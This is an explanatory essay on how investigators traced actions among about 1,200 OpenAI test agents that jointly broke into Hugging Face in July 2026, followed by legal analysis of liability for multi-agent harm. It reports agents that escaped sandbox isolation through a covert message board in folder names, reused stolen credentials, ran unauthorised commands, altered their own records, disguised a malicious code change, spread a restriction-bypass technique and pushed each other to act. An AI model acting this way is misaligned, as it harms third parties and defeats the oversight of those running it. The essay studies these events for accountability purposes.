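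## How did investigators trace actions among 1,200 OpenAI agents?

The people who investigated the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face had six days to trace the actions of about 1,200 agents working on many tasks. They had no answer key, unlike in the benchmarks for automated fault-finding, where a few agents work on one task and an expert has already marked the right answer.

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which an AI must turn a known software flaw into a working attack and retrieve a secret string as proof. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of them in separate sandboxes, with no internet access and no approved way to contact one another. Many had impossible tasks. Some of these agents found that all the agents downloaded software from the same internal server, where any agent could create folders and read the names of the others' folders. They began writing messages in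 the folder names.

About 1,200 agents used this message board between July 8 and July 13, according to Greenblatt. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, mostly hoping to learn how the test was graded. About 95% were instances of one unreleased research model, and the rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol. Fingerprinting the model would have been almost useless, because an investigator who knew that the research model had written a message would still have had about 1,140 possible authors.

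### From a break-in to a company

Investigators first had to find out whose agents they were. Hugging Face announced on July 16 that somebody had broken into its systems. According to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, the company recovered 17,613 of the attackers' actions from about four and a half days, the last two and a half of which they spent inside its infrastructure.

OpenAI's technical report says that on July 20, while following up an alert about its own network, the company found Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had stored in an outside account. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials during its own response. While investigating, it had also found the same outside account and the name of OpenAI's software server. Together, these three matches made it very unlikely that the companies were looking at different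 attackers.

This linked the attack to a responsible company, which Arbel and colleagues call thin identity, but not to a particular agent, because the agents had shared the credentials and the account. Only OpenAI had the traces that could advance the investigation. *Hugging Face CEO Asks OpenAI for Agent Traces, $100M Compute* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, publicly asked for them.

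### Matching messages to their authors

OpenAI let three outsiders see the records: Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, and Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. They worked at OpenAI's offices for six days over three visits. They had a copy of the message board, which held 1.2 million entries because agents had split files into hundreds or thousands of pieces. They eventually also had about 1,300 traces that included the models' reasoning, many of them millions of tokens long.

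The board did not verify who was posting, so each message carried whatever name its author had typed. To establish who wrote a message, the investigators searched the traces for the command that created it. A match is good evidence because it links the message to an action by one process, whatever name that process was using.

Investigators could identify a message's author only if they had that agent's trace, and at first they usually didn't. OpenAI initially supplied about 285 traces, which it chose by searching for signs of the intrusion. When the investigators took 15 messages about Hugging Face from a random sample, they could find the author of only three. OpenAI repeated the exercise on a larger sample and estimated that the collection held roughly 30% of the agents' activity. It then searched for every agent in the test whose trace mentioned the board's location and supplied 1,196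 traces, some of which the investigators already had.

On the third visit, the investigators repeated the check with 100 random messages:

| Result | Messages |
|---|---|
| Found the agent and the action that wrote the message | 93 |
| Found the agent but not the action | 6 |
| Found neither | 1 |

Based on a sample of 100 messages, the true share that investigators could trace to an exact action could plausibly be anywhere from 86% to 97%. That is far better than automated methods do on the benchmarks, but the investigators' task was much easier. They had to identify who wrote a message, which was recorded in a file, rather than whose mistake led to the break-in. The check also covered messages on the board, not the 17,613 actions that Hugging Face had counted.

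Two of the messages that investigators could not match to an exact action came from a single agent. A sandbox reset had erased the part of its trace in which it sent them. When the agent later found the messages on the board, it wrote in its reasoning that it did not remember sending them, so anyone relying on its memory would have looked for a different author.

The traces gave only rough start and end times, which made it hard to put events in order. The investigators estimated the other times from moments when an agent had checked a clock. When they tested this method on about 139,000 known times, the typical error was 12 seconds, but the largest was about nine hours, in a stretch with few clock readings. So they could usually, but not always, tell which of two agents did something first if the gap was more than a few minutes.

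About 7% of the traces contained altered records, although OpenAI's report says that none of the tampering attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. The two reports may be describing different logs.

### The names agents gave themselves

The investigators refer to agents by the names the agents chose. At first they weren't sure these names were reliable, because one agent could use several names and several agents could share one. They could confirm that a name usually belonged to a single agent only after they had the larger collection of traces.

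Many agents took their names from their tasks. The agent that started the main board called itself PHASEONE10841, after the program it had to attack and the number of the flaw. But many agents had the same task. Three agents with the same task number called themselves 23619B, 23619E and 23619F, and an investigator who noticed only the number would have mistaken them for one agent.

Greenblatt's team made a different mistake. Until their third visit, they thought "PHASEONE" was a phase in one of the agents' joint projects, which was understandable because messages full of assignments and the word "PHASEONE" look like a project plan. It was an agent's name, and usually referred to a later agent with the same task, which had organised much of the work. The investigators had mistaken one of the most influential agents for part of the group's activity, and might not have corrected the error if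 OpenAI had not invited them back.

### One chain of handovers

PHASEONE10841 posted its first message late on July 8, after concluding that its task was impossible. About ten hours later, a new agent calling itself PHASEONE[big] (OpenAI removed part of the name from the published report) arrived and asked for its notes. The new agent had the same task and much more of its computing budget left. PHASEONE10841 decided that the new agent could take over its research and posted the notes as a file.

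PHASEONE[big] called the other agent its predecessor. When it read in the notes that somebody had already inspected some source code, it decided it didn't need to check. B treated the February note about the unused table the same way. Through the handover, PHASEONE[big] inherited the research but had no memory of doing it, or even a quasi-memory, since it had only read about the work.

PHASEONE[big] then sent hundreds of assignments to other agents. The investigators estimate that it sent about 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active. Many recipients passed parts of their work to other agents. When the investigators picked 30 agents at random, 9 had received an assignment that led back to PHASEONE[big]. With a sample that small, the true share could be anywhere from about 17% to 48%.

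Even the upper figure wouldn't mean that PHASEONE[big] caused what those agents did. Many agents were already working on the same projects before PHASEONE[big] began to hand out tasks, and it complained of "too many duplicate efforts". An agent that received an assignment may have been about to do the work anyway, just as A and C were about to delete the table. The attack on Hugging Face depended even less on assignments. GPT-5.6 Sol sorted the apparent reasons of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It found an assignment or a division of labour among the reasons of 25 agents, and an interest in the grading program among those of 97. The investigators did not have time to check this sorting closely.

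PHASEONE[big] wasn't a main coordinator of the attack. The attack seems to go back to PHASEONE10841, which wanted a restricted dataset on Hugging Face and asked on July 9 whether anyone had credentials. An agent called 38148c found some the next morning. The investigators think a third agent, MARB051, passed the request from PHASEONE10841 to 38148c, because 38148c wrote in its reasoning that it had to report to "MARB". That is a reasonable guess, but the only evidence for it is that one word.

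On July 11, 38148c found a way to get data out of Hugging Face's servers, and that afternoon JAN183411 became the first agent to run its own commands there. OpenAI's report describes the same events without naming the agents. It attributes the main line of the intrusion to "an instance" of the research model and individual steps to "an agent" or "a separate evaluation workload". Readers can't tell from that wording whether one process took both decisive steps or two did, as the traces indicate.

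PHASEONE10841 started the main board and asked for the credentials, but if it had never run, some other agent might well have taken its place. Other agents had opened a smaller board about five hours earlier, and PHASEONE10841 didn't know about it. Agents in OpenAI's training runs had built another board in May and had found exposed Hugging Face credentials without PHASEONE10841's help. To find out whether another agent would have taken its place, the investigators would have had to rerun the test many times without it, but they couldn't run the research model because OpenAI had shut it down.

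### Copying an idea or inventing it again

The investigators also tried to work out which agents had started the habits that developed among them. One habit was using mailboxes, folders where other agents could leave messages for a particular agent. These were useful because the main list had become very long.

The first clear mailbox appeared on the evening of July 9, but nobody ever posted in it. About five hours later, agent 23619E made its own after running into trouble with the crowded list. It wrote in its reasoning that a mailbox was "not the existing convention" and that it might introduce one. The investigators believe it had the idea independently. A few minutes later, it tried to write to 23619B's mailbox, which did not exist yet.

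The earliest clear case of copying they found came about eight hours later. An agent called H3BLOSC made a mailbox, and within seven minutes another agent had looked inside it and made its own, referring to the "new convention". That mailbox eventually held 124 entries.

Without the reasoning, these two cases would look much the same, since in each an agent made a mailbox after another agent had. Among people, a distinctive idea that appears twice in one place within a few hours is fairly good evidence of copying, but it is much weaker evidence among instances of one model that all have the same cluttered list in front of them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60% of agents that see a mailbox make one, and that 30% would make one without seeing any. A new mailbox would then only double the odds that its maker had seen another. If only 1% would make one without seeing any, it would multiply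 those odds by 60.

The agents' own accounts of where ideas came from aren't reliable either. After PHASEONE10841 posted its first message and others began to reply, it concluded that many agents had discovered messaging at the same time, but most had found its board. Agent 23619E's reasoning is better evidence because it concerns that agent's own decision, not other agents' histories, but a model can leave out something that influenced it. The investigators would have had to show that 23619E had never read the first mailbox's name, which would be difficult with such a long list.

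### Signatures without a starting point

On July 13, an agent announced that it had accidentally impersonated another. It had confused two names, posted under the wrong one and set off an action nobody had wanted. Another agent noted in its reasoning that anyone could post under any name.

Some agents responded by publishing public keys next to their names and signing their messages with the matching private keys. By the end of the day, at least 19 agents had published keys, and the investigators found 429 messages with valid signatures.

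Under the scheme, a message signed with CDA's key came from whoever held that key when it first appeared, but the signature doesn't show who that was. Nothing linked the first key to an earlier use of the name, so an impostor who published a key first would have become the verified owner. The number of keys isn't a reliable count of agents either, because one agent could have made several. JANFE78 and MAR6FE78 each had a key, but the signatures alone can't prove that they were two agents.

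Checking a signature also took effort. At least one agent noticed that a message was signed, considered verifying the signature, and then acted on the message without doing so.

The signatures came too late to help the investigators much. The attack peaked on July 11, and Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on the day the signing began. Signed messages also made up less than 1% of the total. The investigators only partly identified even the agent that introduced the scheme, because they didn't find its trace in their first collection and had no time to search the larger one. They relied on traces, which connected messages to processes, signed or not.

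### What the investigators could not check

OpenAI limited the investigation to events from June 26 to July 13. This excluded the boards that agents had built during training in May and the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions, none of which covered how the behaviour had arisen in training. Six resemble questions that METR had already proposed for such cases, and OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether the test itself had contributed.

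Even within those dates, most traces were missing a little activity because sandboxes had reset or the recording had stopped early. The investigators estimate that they had records of a bit over 90% of what the agents did on the board. Agents had also communicated elsewhere, including on outside services, though apparently much less.

Three people could not read 1,300 traces of that length, so they gave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI provided about $400,000 worth of computing for this. About 5% of the agents under investigation ran the same model. The analysis agents made ordinary mistakes, such as overlooking a large part of the data for one chart and inventing differences between two sets of traces. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about.

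In one case, an agent had submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under an innocent description. The analysis agent that wrote up the incident didn't make clear that this was deceptive. A second analysis agent, asked to review the write-up, suggested that it had if anything overstated the problem, since the other agents on the board had approved the change. This reasoning is particularly bad for attribution because it excuses the individual agent on the basis of the group's consent, which the group had no authority to give. The investigators noticed no outright lies, but they aren't confident that they would have caught one.

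Critics argued that the team was too small, that it started too late to see how the coordination began, and that a report isn't independent if the subject of the investigation can redact it. OpenAI also controlled whether the investigators would have access next time. The arrangement fell short of METR's own standard. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR had said in late July that investigators of a serious incident should be able to run the models involved, see complete traces, interview staff and search the training data. The team got the interviews and eventually nearly complete traces for the period, but it couldn't run the models or search the training data.

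Greenblatt's team had already addressed its independence in the report. The investigators took no payment apart from the free computing. They acknowledge considering whether a report like theirs might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected their judgement calls in drafting and in negotiating redactions. But they stand by their conclusions and say OpenAI removed nothing important beyond the redactions marked in the text.

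The critics are right that one week of records can't establish why the agents behaved as they did. Their argument is weaker about who did what during that week. If OpenAI had withheld the traces of important agents, those agents' messages would still have been on the board, and more than one message in a hundred would have had no matching trace to identify its author. This evidence is limited because OpenAI also supplied the copy of the board, and agents had gained the ability to edit the board shortly before OpenAI copied it.

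### Investigating from the outside

A second group of researchers had no traces to work from. In September, collusion.wiki published an analysis of about 18,000 posts that AI agents had left on public wikis, mainly a disused German one about programming. noze's *Agents coordinating without being told to* attributes the analysis to Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen. The agents were answering timed questions that required looking things up online, and they used the wiki to share answers. The researchers believe these agents were a separate group from the one that attacked Hugging Face.

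Investigators could make a strong case that the agents came from OpenAI. Many agents had names such as "OpenAIResearcher", which anyone could have typed, but other evidence is harder to fake. Of about 17,000 edits on the German wiki, 98.5% came from addresses belonging to Microsoft's cloud service, which OpenAI uses. Soon after an edit, OpenAI's page-reading tool usually fetched the same page. On June 21, visitors began to arrive from addresses registered to OpenAI, and a day later the agents stopped posting. OpenAI has since acknowledged the activity on this wiki, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026).

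The investigators could say much less about individual agents. The posts had more than 3,700 different names, but this isn't a count of agents, for the same reasons that made the Hugging Face investigators cautious about names. The dates the agents put in their names don't help in ordering events, because each agent had apparently been told it was running on a different, random date.

Investigators could sometimes infer influence from timing. One agent posted a technique for getting around its restrictions, and 14 minutes later another reported that it had worked. The second agent probably copied the first. But investigators had no access to the agents' reasoning, so in a case like 23619E's mailbox they could not have told whether an agent had copied an idea or come up with it independently.

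Volunteers have since found likely agent posts on at least 14 other sites, including a wiki for a high school chemistry class. Axios reports that most of these haven't been traced to any company. Although investigators can read those posts in full, they still can't tell which company's agents wrote them, the first question that Hugging Face and OpenAI settled in a day.

### Agents, the group and training

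The two reports on the Hugging Face attack make claims about three different things, and the evidence for them is not equally good.

Claims about individual agents are the best supported, because the traces contain their actions. PHASEONE10841 started the main board, for example, and 38148c posted the credentials. The traces also show that instances of one model didn't all behave alike. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for some hours before the attack, more than 90% joined the attack, but a few declined. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) quotes one that called the activity "clearly unethical" and stayed out. Even 38148c vetoed another agent's proposal to email a dataset's owner from a hijacked account. The attack as a whole can therefore be attributed to the research model, but not to every agent that ran the model.

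Some results belong to the group, because probably no single agent would have achieved them. In one of OpenAI's examples, an agent was about to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems but stopped after noting that its task did not cover this. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first one went ahead. Both agents pass the but-for test, as B and S did. But B had the authority to instruct S, while the agent that posted "GO" was only another participant in the same test, and no one had given it any authority.

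The test itself also contributed. It had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. This is good evidence that impossible tasks drove agents to the board, and OpenAI could fix those tasks without knowing which agent did what.

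Claims about training have the weakest public evidence because they come from OpenAI alone. Greenblatt's team could not examine the training. OpenAI searched the records of a training run that had contributed to the research model. It found that unauthorised communication between agents stayed about equally common during the run but became more serious, with agents sharing more data. Training had also sometimes rewarded agents for breaking into parts of their environment. OpenAI believes the communication began as a side effect of teaching models to work together with an approved tool.

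The history of the board fits that explanation. On July 6, OpenAI moved to a fresh server, which erased every message, so agents can't have learned from the old messages when they built a new board by a different method within about two days. OpenAI notes that the agents responsible had trained during the period when an earlier board existed, so the habit may have persisted in their weights. But they also faced the same impossible tasks on the same kind of shared server, and a model without that training might have built a board too. To find out whether the training mattered, someone would have to train a model without those episodes and give it the same test.

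## Who can be held liable when the responsible agent cannot be singled out?

A victim can usually hold the company that ran the agents liable without proving which agent caused the harm. This is harder when several companies ran agents that could have caused it, and harder still when no human could reasonably have prevented it.

Suppose a customer loses $90,000 because of the deleted table. The customer can't sue A, B, C or S, because none of them is a legal person or owns anything. The claim has to be against a human or a company.

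### One company behind every agent

On one influential view, the law only needs to find the human or company behind the agent. Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, argue that people are always the real parties in such cases. Many legal rules depend on what somebody intended, and AI programs don't have intentions as humans do, so those rules might let the people who use AI escape liability. They would instead hold these people to objective standards such as reasonable care, so that a company wouldn't owe its customers less care because it replaced an employee with software.

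Employer liability is the obvious model. An employer is liable for wrongs that its employees commit within the scope of their work, and Arbel and colleagues point out that a corporation can be liable even when nobody knows which employee was at fault. If A, B, C and S were employees of one company, the customer would only have to show that one of them wrongly deleted the table at work, because the company would be liable whichever one did it.

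The analogy fails because an employer's liability depends on an employee having done something wrong, and software owes nobody a legal duty. A court could avoid this problem by asking whether a reasonable database administrator would have deleted a table because of an undated note. Or the customer could sue the company for its own carelessness, since principals are also liable for supervising their agents badly. The company gave every process an account that could delete any table and had no rule requiring approval. The customer could prove both facts without identifying a particular agent.

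*Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) cites a warning that companies could reduce their liability by controlling their AI less, because a principal's liability often depends on how much control it has over its agent. But *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 Canadian decision that rejected Air Canada's claim that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. California's Civil Code also bars the defense that an AI acted autonomously.

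The company might also say that it could not have foreseen the deletion. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* argues that a developer shouldn't escape liability because the path to the harm was new or obscure. According to Blycha and colleagues, the kind of harm has to be foreseeable, but not exactly how it happens, and companies can learn from published incidents which kinds to expect. After the PocketOS incident, a company could hardly claim that it could not have foreseen an agent deleting live data.

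### Sub-agents, contractors and developers

The common law of agency, which governs people who act on someone else's behalf, already has rules for subagents. As Kolt explains, an agent can normally appoint one only if it reasonably believes that its principal consents, or in an emergency when it can't reach the principal. The agent is then responsible to the principal for what the subagent does.

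If B were a person, the company could therefore make B pay for S's mistake, unless the company had promised otherwise when it instructed B. But these rules apply only to people, companies and other bodies that can have legal rights and duties. B has no legal duties and no money, so the company is responsible for S instead. Kolt uses agency law to identify questions that new rules should answer, such as whether a sub-agent must report to the human principal or only to the AI that appointed it. S reported only to B, so the company might not have heard about the deletion until a customer complained.

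If S belongs to a contractor, the contractor is a second possible defendant. The customer may be unable to show whether the contractor's agent, S, or the company's agent, B, was at fault, which makes it hard to hold each owner liable for its own agent. Kolt suggests asking instead who was best able to prevent the harm and who has the resources to put it right. The company could have restricted the account, and the contractor could have made S check before deleting anything. A court could establish both facts without deciding which agent made the worse mistake.

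The model's developer may be liable too. *How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms* (Herbosch, 2025) argues that today's agents resemble ordinary products, and that negligence and product liability law can handle them with some adjustments. Developers can usually prevent defects most cheaply, but users who understand a tool's limits should be liable for using it recklessly. On this view, the developer might be liable for a model that readily deletes tables without checking, and the company for giving that model access to a live database.

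The customer would find this hard to prove, because even a carefully trained model makes mistakes. Herbosch suggests borrowing the "loss of chance" rule from medical malpractice, which multiplies the total harm by the probability that carelessness caused it. Suppose better training would have cut the chance of losing the table from 90% to 60%. Carelessness then accounts for about a third of such losses. The customer's claim would fail under the usual standard, which requires showing that the developer more likely than not caused the loss. A loss-of-chance rule would award a third of the $90,000, or $30,000. The rule helps when it is unclear whether carelessness caused the loss, but the customer still has to know whose carelessness it was.

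### Several companies, each with a copy

In a harder version of the case, three companies share the database. Each starts one copy from the same saved state, lets it use the shared account and requires no approval for deletions. One copy deletes the table, and nobody can tell whose it was. Each company has a one-in-three chance of having run that copy, so under the usual standard the customer gets nothing from any of them, even though one of them ran it.

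Courts have several ways to avoid this result. If the companies had planned the clean-up together, they could be jointly liable, and the customer could collect the full $90,000 from any of them. But the customer couldn't prove a joint plan by showing that the three copies behaved alike, because copies of one saved state often act the same way without communicating.

Alternative liability can apply even when the defendants had no joint plan. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters carelessly fired toward a third, and a pellet hit him in the eye. He couldn't prove whose gun it came from. The Supreme Court of California required each shooter to prove that he had not caused the injury, and since neither could, both were liable for all of it. If a court did the same here, each company would have to prove that its copy hadn't deleted the table. That seems reasonable, because the companies, not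 the customer, decide what their agents' logs record.

But both hunters in *Summers* fired, while only one copy sent a command. If sending it was the careless act, the other two companies are like hunters who aimed but never fired, and *Summers* doesn't apply to them. If the careless act was giving an unsupervised agent the power to delete tables, all three companies did that and the comparison is much closer. The rule also works best when everyone who might have caused the harm is in court. If somebody had started a fourth copy without telling anyone, that copy could have caused the harm instead of any of the three defendants' copies.

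Market-share liability deals with larger groups. *The Death of Causation* (Gifford, 2006) describes how victims of mass-produced products often can't identify the manufacturer whose product harmed them. The best-known case, *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), concerned DES, a drug prescribed to prevent miscarriages. Daughters of women who took it developed cancer many years later and couldn't tell which manufacturer had made their mothers' pills. The Supreme Court of California allowed them to recover damages from manufacturers in proportion to each one's market share.

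For agents, the number of copies could replace market share. If the three companies had run one, one and four copies, they would pay $15,000, $15,000 and $60,000. Copies with the same weights are a little like pills made to the same formula, but they may have different instructions and permissions. If the four copies could only read the database, the company that ran them added no risk of deletion and should pay nothing. Dividing liability by market share is also fair only over many cases, as each manufacturer comes to pay for roughly the harm it caused. After a single deletion, two of the three companies would be paying for somebody else's mistake.

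### The case against making everyone pay

American courts hold groups liable in many settings, from medical malpractice to evictions from public housing. According to Boston College's *BCLR February 2021 Issue* (2021), the usual justification is that group members will watch one another, take precautions and help identify the wrongdoer. *The Case Against Collective Liability* (Dillbary, 2021) argues that collective liability can instead encourage people who know who did it to stay silent, lie or conspire to lie.

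This could happen with the three companies. If nobody identifies the copy, each company pays $30,000. Suppose the first company's copy deleted the table, and only the second company has a log that proves it. Releasing the log would save the second company $30,000 and cost the first an extra $60,000. The first could therefore pay the second $40,000 to destroy the log, and both would be better off. The third company would still pay $30,000, although its copy had no part in the deletion.

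A company that expects to split the damages with others has less reason to keep good records, since they might show that it should pay the full amount. A court could discourage this by charging a larger share to any company that can't produce the logs it was supposed to keep, but only if the law already specified which logs to keep.

*Of Sinners and Scapegoats* (2023) considers the same choice in criminal law. When one unidentified member of a group commits a crime, a court could punish everyone, no one or only some of them. If it punishes everyone, most of them may have done nothing more than be present. That objection is weaker against switching off A, B and C than against jailing three people, but it still applies to making companies pay and to cutting off customers because their provider's agent happened to be a copy of another company's.

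### Why find the agent if a company can pay?

Arbel and colleagues agree that the law needs thin identity, the link from an AI's action to a responsible human or organisation. They compare it to the rules that make banks verify who their customers are. Establishing this link will often be difficult because anyone who uses an agent risks being liable for it, so even honest users would prefer their agents to be hard to trace. Starting another instance is also far easier than stealing somebody's identity.

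But Arbel and colleagues don't think thin identity is enough. If a Walmart employee murders several people, Walmart might be liable if it ordered the killings or ignored obvious warnings. But usually the company couldn't have known, and the employee is the person best placed to prevent the murders. A legal system that could punish only Walmart would do little to deter such employees. Similarly, even careful users and developers can't check every decision an agent makes, since that would remove most of the reason for having one. Arbel and colleagues therefore want penalties that affect the agent itself. This requires thick identity, which divides AI processes into agents with stable, coherent goals.

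A penalty won't deter the wrongdoer if the agents are divided up wrongly, as with the twins Anna and Betty. If the twins share a goal, Anna could even protect her property by giving it to Betty before a court seizes it. In the deleted-table case, if each copy's goal is to finish its own task, taking away A's budget does nothing to discourage B. If all three share the goal of a tidy database, whoever finishes the job, penalizing B alone does little to hinder that goal, since A and C can carry on.

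Herbosch concedes that the law may need to pay more attention to agents' own behavior as they become more capable. The attack on Hugging Face, which no human ordered, suggests that it may already need to. Still, it is strange to compare an agent to an employee. Courts can punish an employee who commits murder because the same person is there at the trial, but S may have stopped running seconds after it deleted the table.

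### How an algorithmic corporation would work

Arbel and colleagues try to solve this problem with a new kind of company, the algorithmic corporation or "A-corp", which humans own and AIs run. It would work like this:

1. Its human owners register it and disclose who they are. If they sell it, they have to record the sale publicly.
2. The A-corp can own property, make contracts, sue and be sued in its own name.
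3. A manager AI receives a secret digital key. To act for the A-corp in law, an AI must present a certificate that only this key, or a permission issued with it, can produce.
4. The manager gives other AIs limited permissions. One instance might be able to inspect network settings but not change them, while another could spend up to $100.
5. A bank or other business checks the certificate and its limits against a public registry before it deals with the AI.
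6. Whatever an AI does with the A-corp's credentials counts as the A-corp's own act. The A-corp can't argue that a sub-agent went beyond its instructions, because the law doesn't recognise the sub-agent as a separate actor.

If A, B, C and S had belonged to one A-corp and the deletion had carried its certificate, the customer could sue the A-corp without knowing which of them sent the command, even if all four had used the same key. The A-corp therefore handles the ambiguity about copies well, at least for the customer. Its engineers would still have to find out which process to repair.

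The customer might not recover much, though. The owners would have limited liability, so they could normally lose only what they had put into the A-corp. If it held $10,000, the customer would be $80,000 short. Courts could make the owners pay more if they had given the A-corp too little money, mixed its funds with their own or used it to hide fraud. People who ordered the wrongdoing or carelessly built the AI would also remain liable. Arbel and colleagues defend the limit partly by arguing that charging owners for harm they couldn't have prevented deters nobody. That is reasonable as an argument about deterrence, but the limit leaves the customer with the loss even though the owners chose to use the AI and would have kept the profits. Ayres and Balkin want the companies that create such risks to pay for them. Arbel and colleagues say they would accept wider liability if experience showed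 it was needed.

A more basic weakness is that the certificates work only when another party has a chance to check them, as a bank does before it transfers money. An agent that breaks into a network with a stolen password doesn't present a certificate, and neither does a drone that crashes into a house. Arbel and colleagues recognize that voluntary registration can't protect strangers, so they would make it compulsory for agents and require businesses to check certificates. This would make it harder for unregistered agents to operate, but after a break-in, investigators would still need ordinary evidence to connect the intruder with an A-corp.

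### Would control of resources create coherent agents?

The A-corp is also supposed to create thick identity without anyone having to work out which AIs share which goals. An AI needs computing power, and usually money, to pursue any goal. If an A-corp owns those resources, its manager has good reason to protect them. The manager will share full control only with AIs whose goals match its own, and give the rest narrow permissions.

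Arbel and colleagues imagine two Claude instances, one that has to book a flight to Istanbul and one that has to book a flight to Copenhagen. If the Istanbul instance controls the A-corp, it might at first let the other only look up the price of a car to the airport. If it mistakenly handed over full control, the two could spend all the money on rival trips. A-corps that make such mistakes will run out of money and disappear, so over time most of the survivors should have coherent goals. Courts can then influence them by taking their assets.

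This argument is plausible for long-lived AIs that trade for a living, since ordinary companies come to have some unity of purpose in the same way. It is less convincing for mistakes. Even if A, B and C had shared identical goals and been fully loyal to the A-corp, the table would still have been lost, because the note was wrong. The threat of a $90,000 loss might have led them to check the note or make a backup, but only if they took account of a penalty that would come long after their task ended.

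Selection has a similar gap, because bankruptcy eliminates an A-corp but the model that ran it may be running thousands of others. A-corps can also survive by hiding the harm they do, as some human companies have.

Arbel and colleagues raise and answer three objections. One is that they treat AIs too much like people, who obey the law partly because they fear punishment. They reply that an AI does not need to fear anything as long as penalties change its behavior. They have also built an online simulation in which readers can watch language models respond to legal penalties. But a model that responds to a penalty described in its prompt may not behave the same way during a long task in which nobody mentions one.

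Another objection is that an AI might behave well until it had enough resources to turn on its owners, and that an A-corp would help it gather them. They reply that resources inside an A-corp are visible and can be confiscated, that a legal way to prosper makes rebellion less attractive, and that other A-corps would have reason to defend a system they profit from. The last point holds only if those A-corps don't share the rebel's goals, and they might well share them if most ran copies of the same model.

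The final objection is that A-corps could end up owning much of the economy. Arbel and colleagues reply that the profits of automation may well go to a few AI companies otherwise, and that governments could tax A-corps and share out the proceeds. The tax proposal assumes that voters would still have the power to tax them.

A difficulty that seems at least as serious, raised in a footnote, is that the A-corp's assets belong to its human owners, who could take out all the money and close it down. AIs therefore have a stake in its success only if the owners let them spend some of the money on their own goals. Arbel and colleagues think owners of successful A-corps might agree to this as a kind of salary, but it is hard to see why many owners would pay software that already does what they ask.

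### Objections from outside

Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026) quotes a paper by Shruti Rajagopalan that argues that making AI a legal person is neither necessary nor sufficient. The law has treated non-human things as persons for two thousand years, including corporations, Hindu idols and rivers. But each acted through human officeholders, whom the authorities could find, question, prosecute and replace. An A-corp would have human owners but no human officeholders. If it deleted a table, a court could take its money but might have only an AI to question about why, and that AI's memory of the event might belong to another process.

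*The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) concludes that attributing an AI's conduct to people achieves what supporters of AI personhood want without the moral implications of personhood. *On the legal responsibility of artificially intelligent agents* (Waltermann, 2021) sees less conflict between holding AIs responsible and holding people responsible. It argues that because people construct legal responsibility, a legislature could hold both an AI and the people behind it responsible, so the people couldn't escape responsibility by blaming the AI. The A-corp could work this way if its owners' liability were broad enough.

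*Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents*, a CLS Blue Sky Blog post by Arbel and colleagues, reports that Argentina's government sent its Congress a bill on May 29, 2026 to allow "Automated Companies" run entirely by AI agents. The historian Yuval Noah Harari objected that corporate personhood would give AI a master key to the financial, economic and political systems. Arbel and colleagues reply that AI agents are entering those systems anyway, and that it is better for them to do so under registered names and with assets a court can seize.

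But they also criticize the bill for having no registry of keys and not requiring an automated company to disclose who owns it. The bill would make the company pay for harm its agents cause and include "Automatizada" in its name, but a victim might have no way to find out which company owed the compensation.

### Registering agents that other agents create

In November 2026, Blycha and colleagues proposed registering each AI agent as a legal object, without making it a legal person, and tying it to at least one identified person or organisation. Their definition of an agent includes agents created by other agents, even as copies of themselves, and systems of several agents acting together.

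Under this definition, A, B, C and S could each be an agent, and so could the four of them together. This would make agents hard to count, but it matters less for liability because every entry in the registry would lead to a person or company. While an agent worked, software would check its proposed actions against contracts and laws, and cancelling the agent's authority would act as a legal kill switch.

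The registry, like the A-corp, would have trouble with agents outside the system. An agent that copies itself to another server without permission won't register the copy. The proposal relies on organisations refusing to deal with unregistered agents, and it lists participants outside the system among its limits. The system also hasn't been tested in practice yet.

Blycha and colleagues also ask whether whoever is responsible for an orchestrator should be strictly liable for its whole swarm, that is, without any proof of carelessness. This would make the customer's case easy, since the company would have to pay no matter which process sent the command. They warn that companies might stop using agents if they had no practical way to manage or insure against that risk. That may be acceptable where the agents could do serious damage, because a company's failure to find an insurer suggests that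 the risk it is asking others to take is high.

### Suing the company over the whole system

California is suing OpenAI without needing to name a responsible agent. In *People of the State of California v. OpenAI Foundation*, filed on November 16, 2026, the state alleges that OpenAI endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing highly capable models without adequate safeguards or monitoring. According to Blycha and colleagues, the suit also accuses the company of making misleading public statements about safety, and it follows several alleged cyberattacks, including the one on Hugging Face.

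The state therefore has to prove what OpenAI knew and what precautions it took, not which agent posted the stolen credentials or first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers. Evidence about the message board that OpenAI's agents had built in May, and about whether anyone at the company should have noticed it, could matter more than evidence of which agent did what in July. The traces of individual agents may still be useful as examples of behavior that better monitoring would have caught.

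Florida took a similar approach in June when it sued over the safety of ChatGPT. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) reports that the state named five OpenAI companies and their chief executive as defendants, with claims including negligence and strict liability.

A suit like California's is possible because OpenAI and Hugging Face had already established whose agents carried out the attack. But the owners of wikis with untraced agent posts would have nobody to sue, even if those posts had done serious damage.
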